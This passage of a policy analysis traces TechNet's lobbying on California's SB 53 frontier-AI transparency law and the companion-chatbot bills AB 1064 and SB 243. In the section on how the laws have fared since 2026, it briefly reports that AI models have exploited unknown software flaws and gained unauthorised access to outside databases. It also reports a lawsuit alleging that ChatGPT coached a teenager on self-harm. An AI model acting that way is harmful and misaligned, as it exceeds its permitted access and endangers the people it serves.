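The August list puts TechNet under "Opposition", but TechNet may have kept its conditional position from April. SIIA appears under the same heading, and another analysis from that week quotes SIIA as opposing the bill "unless amended". SIIA's remaining complaints were that the bill applied to existing and low-risk systems, and TechNet had made both complaints as part of the coalition.

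### SB 53 and the late amendments

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener used their June 2025 report to expand SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His office presented the new disclosure duties as an application of the report's "trust, but verify" approach in its July announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

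SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but does not set a level of safety they must reach. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also bars them from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a violation.

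The Assembly committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main changes they list.

| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
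| Updating who the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

In a joint letter on that version, TechNet, the Chamber and CCIA thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in the safety frameworks and for changing the summaries in transparency reports, so at least those two changes addressed their concerns. They had also written on 12 July, before most of the amendments that narrowed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry as a whole. It is not clear how much TechNet contributed.

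*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Contractors lost their protection, even though the people who look for dangerous behaviour in models are often outside testers and auditors.

### What TechNet still wanted from SB 53

In their joint letter, TechNet and its co-signers first objected to the revenue threshold, a change that would have broadened the bill. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the governor's experts had done in giving the same warning. But DeepSeek's best-known models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill's computing threshold, so removing the revenue threshold alone would not have covered them. The signers also overstated how much the bill exempted smaller frontier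 developers, which still had to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

They wanted the bill to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. This was a narrower version of their 2024 argument about open models. The request was reasonable because the original developer may not know what the other company has done.

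Their objections to the reporting duties were weaker. They said sending the state a summary of internal risks every three months was unnecessary, but the bill let developers propose another reasonable schedule. They worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. The bill exempted the summaries from public records requests and limited access to staff who needed them, though no legal safeguard can rule out a breach. They also said a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The bill required only a short statement by then and let the company amend it.

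The signers argued that existing whistleblower law was enough and that a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety was too subjective a test. Yet they praised federal law for protecting employees who report "substantial and specific dangers", which is the same test. The governor's experts had identified a gap in existing protections: many cover only reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

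Finally, the signers wanted lower penalties for technical errors and 60 days to correct violations. They described the penalty as "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million was the maximum and the amount depended on the severity of the violation. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

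None of these requests succeeded. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) shows the 5 September text returning to the Senate for its final vote, and CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows no substantive change between that text and the law. There was little time for changes, because California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote and the session ended in mid-September.

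Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* names TechNet among the opponents but quotes the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which promised to keep working with the governor and legislators. Any reaction TechNet published is harder to find.

### "Oppose" and "oppose unless amended" in practice

The SB 1047 letters contain many criticisms but no list of changes that would have ended the signers' opposition. Their main argument was that the state should leave the subject to the federal government, and no amendment could have resolved that objection. The SB 53 letter accepts that California will legislate and proposes changes, which Wiener could negotiate over.

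Industry groups took different positions on SB 53 and wanted different final outcomes. The Assembly committee's analysis lists TechNet, the Chamber, CCIA and the Insights Association as "oppose unless amended", and the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association as opposed. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the Consumer Technology Association urged Newsom to veto the bill, but says only that TechNet's joint letter opposed it unless amended. The committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.

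KQED reported TechNet's conditional position on SB 53 simply as opposition. TechNet's lobbying reports would also list SB 1047 and SB 53 the same way, although TechNet had wanted to stop SB 1047 and rewrite SB 53.

### The two laws since January 2026

AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had already sued California over AB 2013 in late December 2025, claiming that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets.

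SB 53 has become a model for other states. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws weaken the case for exempting California's developers from state rules, but they also bring the country closer to the patchwork of state laws that TechNet and its allies warned about in 2024.

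It is still uncertain how well the incident reports work, because the state's first annual summary of them is not due until January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that AI models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and urges California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The late amendments may make that harder, because they limited several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A model that broke into a database without injuring anyone might not trigger a report.

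The state has also returned to independent audits, which Wiener had cut from SB 53. In 2026 Newsom signed laws that his office describes as the first American standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Such standards could address one of the objections TechNet and its co-signers made to AB 1018, that AI auditors had no professional rules to follow.

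## Companion chatbot bills (AB 1064, SB 243)

TechNet opposed both companion chatbot bills that the Legislature passed in September 2025. It led the industry coalition against SB 243, and it signed two CCIA letters and bought advertisements against AB 1064. On 13 October, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

Supporters of both bills pointed to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old from Orange County had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son on self-harm.

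### A ban with an exception, and a set of safeguards

The May version of AB 1064, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, covered companion chatbots as well as AI systems that collect children's biometric information or give children social scores (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). By September it covered only companion chatbots. A company could not offer one to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) lists these as encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or crime, offering mental health therapy, engaging in sexually explicit exchanges, and putting engagement ahead of preventing these harms. The bill also let people sue.

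Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 applied to users of all ages and let companies offer companion chatbots if they followed certain procedures. Padilla cut the bill heavily on 4 September. The table compares the July version, from the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), with the version that passed, from the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025).

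| Provision | July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Users who might reasonably be misled, and all known minors; three-hour reminders only for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that refers users to crisis services | Kept |
| Unpredictable rewards that keep people using the chatbot | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent them | Not among the main provisions |
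| Independent audits | Required | Removed |
| Annual reports to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often chatbots raised the subject | Number of crisis referrals, and the protocols in use |
| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Video games and smart speakers as well |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed | Kept |

### TechNet's letter on SB 243

TechNet mainly objected that the definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose models. In the letter that the floor analysis quotes, TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock interview meets a user's "social needs", and whether one that can draw on earlier queries is sustaining a relationship, as the definition required. It argued that people are much less likely to mistake a general-purpose model for a human.

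Padilla (2025) refused to exclude models like ChatGPT, writing in *Letter to Colleague SB 243* that people regularly use them as companions. The floor analysis has some evidence for each side. In a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a small subset used it as a companion, but those who did reported greater loneliness. TechNet's point about confusion applies only to the notices. The crisis protocol is for users who express suicidal thoughts, which they may do even when they know ChatGPT is software.

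TechNet also wanted the Attorney General alone to enforce the bill. It warned that private lawsuits would punish trivial failures, such as a glitch that stopped a three-hour reminder from appearing. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had already answered that example in July, explaining that only someone who had suffered real harm could sue, so a missed reminder would not be enough by itself. That is a good answer on the law, but a company might still have to pay lawyers to argue over whether its mistake caused a user's distress.

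### The letters on AB 1064

CCIA, TechNet, the Chamber, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California signed both letters against AB 1064. CCIA (2025) sent the first to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 18 August, when the bill's definition of a companion chatbot still resembled SB 243's. The signers argued that even a technical support bot would meet that definition. They cited a theory that counts "affection" and "behavioral confirmation" among people's social needs, and reasoned that a bot meets the first by being polite and the second by telling customers they followed the right steps. They wrote that the definition might cover nearly any text tool, "effectively prohibiting minors from any use of AI tools".

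The example was strained, but Bauer-Kahan acted on it in her September amendments, which excluded customer service bots and rewrote the definition of a companion chatbot. Such a chatbot now had to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The signers had also objected to the bill's ban on knowingly or recklessly training AI on children's personal information. They pointed out that a parent who gives a ten-year-old's date of birth when asking for a birthday poem is supplying such information. They later stopped objecting to the ban, so it seems to have been removed.

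In CCIA's (2025) letter of 19 September, the signers thanked her for the amendments but still asked Newsom to veto the bill. They wrote that most chatbots would meet the conditions on memory and personal dialogue, which is probably true, so the bill's scope depended largely on the condition about emotional questions. They complained that the bill didn't define "emotion-based" and that the term might cover a bot that asks whether a user needs anything, on the theory that a desire is an emotion. That reading is far-fetched. A better example was their chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state, as mental health professionals often recommend.

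The signers also left out half of the bill's central rule when they told Newsom that developers could not make a companion chatbot available to a child. They did not mention the exception for chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of the listed harms. That exception might have been narrow in practice, which is a stronger reason for calling AB 1064 a ban than any the signers gave. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had noted that users can often manipulate chatbots with safeguards into giving harmful responses, and a company that knew this would struggle to call such a response unforeseeable.

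The signers wrote that teachers would be less able to show students how to use AI and would have fewer suitable tools. The bill would not have covered a maths tutor that never asked unprompted about feelings, but it might have covered one that noticed a pupil's frustration and asked about it. The American Innovators Network's *Don't Let AB 1064 Stifle Innovation in Tech* cites chatbots that detect frustration as a benefit the bill ignored. Bauer-Kahan's page on the bill, the California State Assembly's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, describes the target more narrowly, as companion chatbots with features linked to depression, self-harm and disordered eating. She told Lima-Strong that chatbots for children should be "safe by design".

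The signers objected to private lawsuits here too, expecting lawyers to stretch the bill's vague terms. They also raised free speech, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Their weakest argument was that the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax, an estimate they made by applying forecasts of AI's effect on the economy to California's tax revenue. A bill about children's companion chatbots could hardly cause a loss that large, because the state would have to miss the main economic gains from AI altogether.

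### Both coalitions split over SB 243

CCIA and TechNet agreed on AB 1064 but disagreed on SB 243. CCIA's Aodhan Downey came to see SB 243 as "more of a reasonable and tailored approach", and Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, called it "practical, targeted, and workable". The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that small companies could not afford the lawsuits SB 243 would allow.

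TechNet was less hostile to SB 243 than the Network was, but did not support it. Boykin told Lima-Strong that AB 1064 "imposes vague and unworkable restrictions", and that SB 243 "establishes clearer rules" but still left TechNet with "concerns with its approach". The September amendments to SB 243 help explain this position. TechNet's coalition had complained about the bill's notices, reports, audits, definition of companion chatbots, and lawsuits. Padilla dropped the audits and cut back the notices, but kept general-purpose models in the bill and the right to sue.

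A CCIA director told the Daily Journal that she believed TechNet would ask Newsom to veto SB 243. It is unclear whether TechNet did. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) still described TechNet as an opponent of both bills after the governor acted.

Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, all original supporters of Padilla's bill, withdrew their support over the same amendments just before the final vote. The Tech Oversight Project objected to the exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay of reporting until July 2027. It also objected that safeguards for minors applied only when an operator had "actual knowledge" of a user's age, which it said operators could easily ignore. The paediatricians feared that parents would wrongly believe their children were protected. The September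 analysis still lists the Transparency Coalition, another early supporter, as backing the bill.

Padilla replied that he had wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the Legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. By 22 September, nearly 70 organisations were urging him to sign AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

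### TechNet's advertisements and the reporting rules

TechNet began advertising against AB 1064 in September. Lima-Strong found more than a dozen of its ads in Meta's political ad library. TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on these ads, in which it warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics, including over two dozen attacking AB 1064. The library covers only Meta's platforms, so TechNet may have spent more elsewhere.

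Spending of this kind generally has to appear in a lobbying report. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More*, reportable payments include money spent "soliciting or urging" others to contact an official to influence legislation. TechNet's ads urged the public to tell the governor to veto the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). The Commission's lobbying manual treats attempts to influence either the governor or legislators as lobbying. The Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* (2016) describes a close parallel, in which an employer pays for commercials urging people to contact their legislators about a crime bill.

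If TechNet paid Meta the $10,000 directly before the end of September, its third-quarter report should name Meta and mark the payment as advertising. If it paid an agency, the report would name the agency instead, perhaps with a larger sum. Neither entry would mention AB 1064. TechNet's *The Impact of CA AB 1018* shows that the group had also announced a campaign against AB 1018 on 18 August, so its advertising total for the quarter probably covers both campaigns.

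The AB 1018 campaign is a less clear case. In *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California’s Economy*, TechNet said the campaign's purpose was to "educate policymakers". An ad that criticises a bill without asking anyone to contact an official does not obviously solicit or urge anything. But the rules also cover expenses that a filer would not have incurred except to influence legislation, which seems broad enough to include the campaign.

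TechNet's third-quarter lobbying report was not yet due while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bills, so Meta's ad library was the better source. It also showed the content of the ads.

### The veto message and TechNet's response

Newsom wrote in his veto message that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent", but argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely, and that keeping them away from it would not prepare them for a future in which it is everywhere. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) quotes the message at length.

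TechNet thanked Newsom the same day for his "thoughtful consideration". Boykin said TechNet shared the bill's goal, but that the bill threatened students' access to learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments" and crisis response. Newsom's message did not mention medicine or crisis response. It was closer to the letters TechNet had signed, which also warned of a de facto ban and of students learning less about AI, but it did not take up the letters' arguments about lawsuits, free speech or lost tax revenue.

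Newsom therefore accepted an argument that TechNet had made, but he could have heard it from many others. In July, a month before TechNet signed its first letter, CCIA said that AB 1064 "effectively bans" any AI system minors might use. Kovacevich and the American Innovators Network also warned about educational tools. The Daily Journal found that Google and Meta both reported lobbying on AB 1064. Each spent far more in Sacramento than TechNet. Meta is also a TechNet member, so their influence is hard to separate. Newsom's office had worked with Padilla on SB 243, so the governor may have preferred that approach before the veto requests arrived.

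Bauer-Kahan said Newsom had sided with "Big Tech", and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Both claims are about the industry as a whole. TechNet got only half of what it wanted, because Newsom signed SB 243. The outcome was closer to what CCIA and the Chamber of Progress had asked for.

### SB 243 as law and the bills of 2026

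In StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media complained that SB 243 would not stop companies from giving children chatbots that promote self-harm. This slightly understates the law, which requires a protocol for preventing such content. But SB 243 does not require companies to show that a chatbot is safe before offering it to children, as AB 1064 would have.

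When Padilla proposed to expand the new law, SB 243, through SB 300, TechNet (2026) led a letter of 9 January asking the Senate Judiciary Committee to let SB 243 take effect first. The signers objected to amending a law that nobody had yet enforced.

Newsom had promised to work on a children's bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, though Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) found it unclear what would satisfy him. According to GovTech, Common Sense Media returned with a new measure that set safety standards and moved away from restricting particular features, an approach that could have shut young people out of AI entirely. The change answered Newsom's main objection fairly directly.

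In the Legislature, Padilla wrote SB 1119, and Bauer-Kahan joined Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on AB 2023. The Chamber and its co-signers took an "oppose unless amended" position on both. The Chamber called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction" in April (CalChamber, 2026) and used the same words about AB 2023 in June (CalChamber, 2026). In both letters, it said that the Legislature was a better place to settle the issue than a ballot initiative. The Chamber had opposed AB 1064 outright, and the threat of a ballot measure probably helped soften its position.

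The 2026 session produced a law on children's use of chatbots, and it includes the private right to sue that TechNet had opposed in both 2025 bills.
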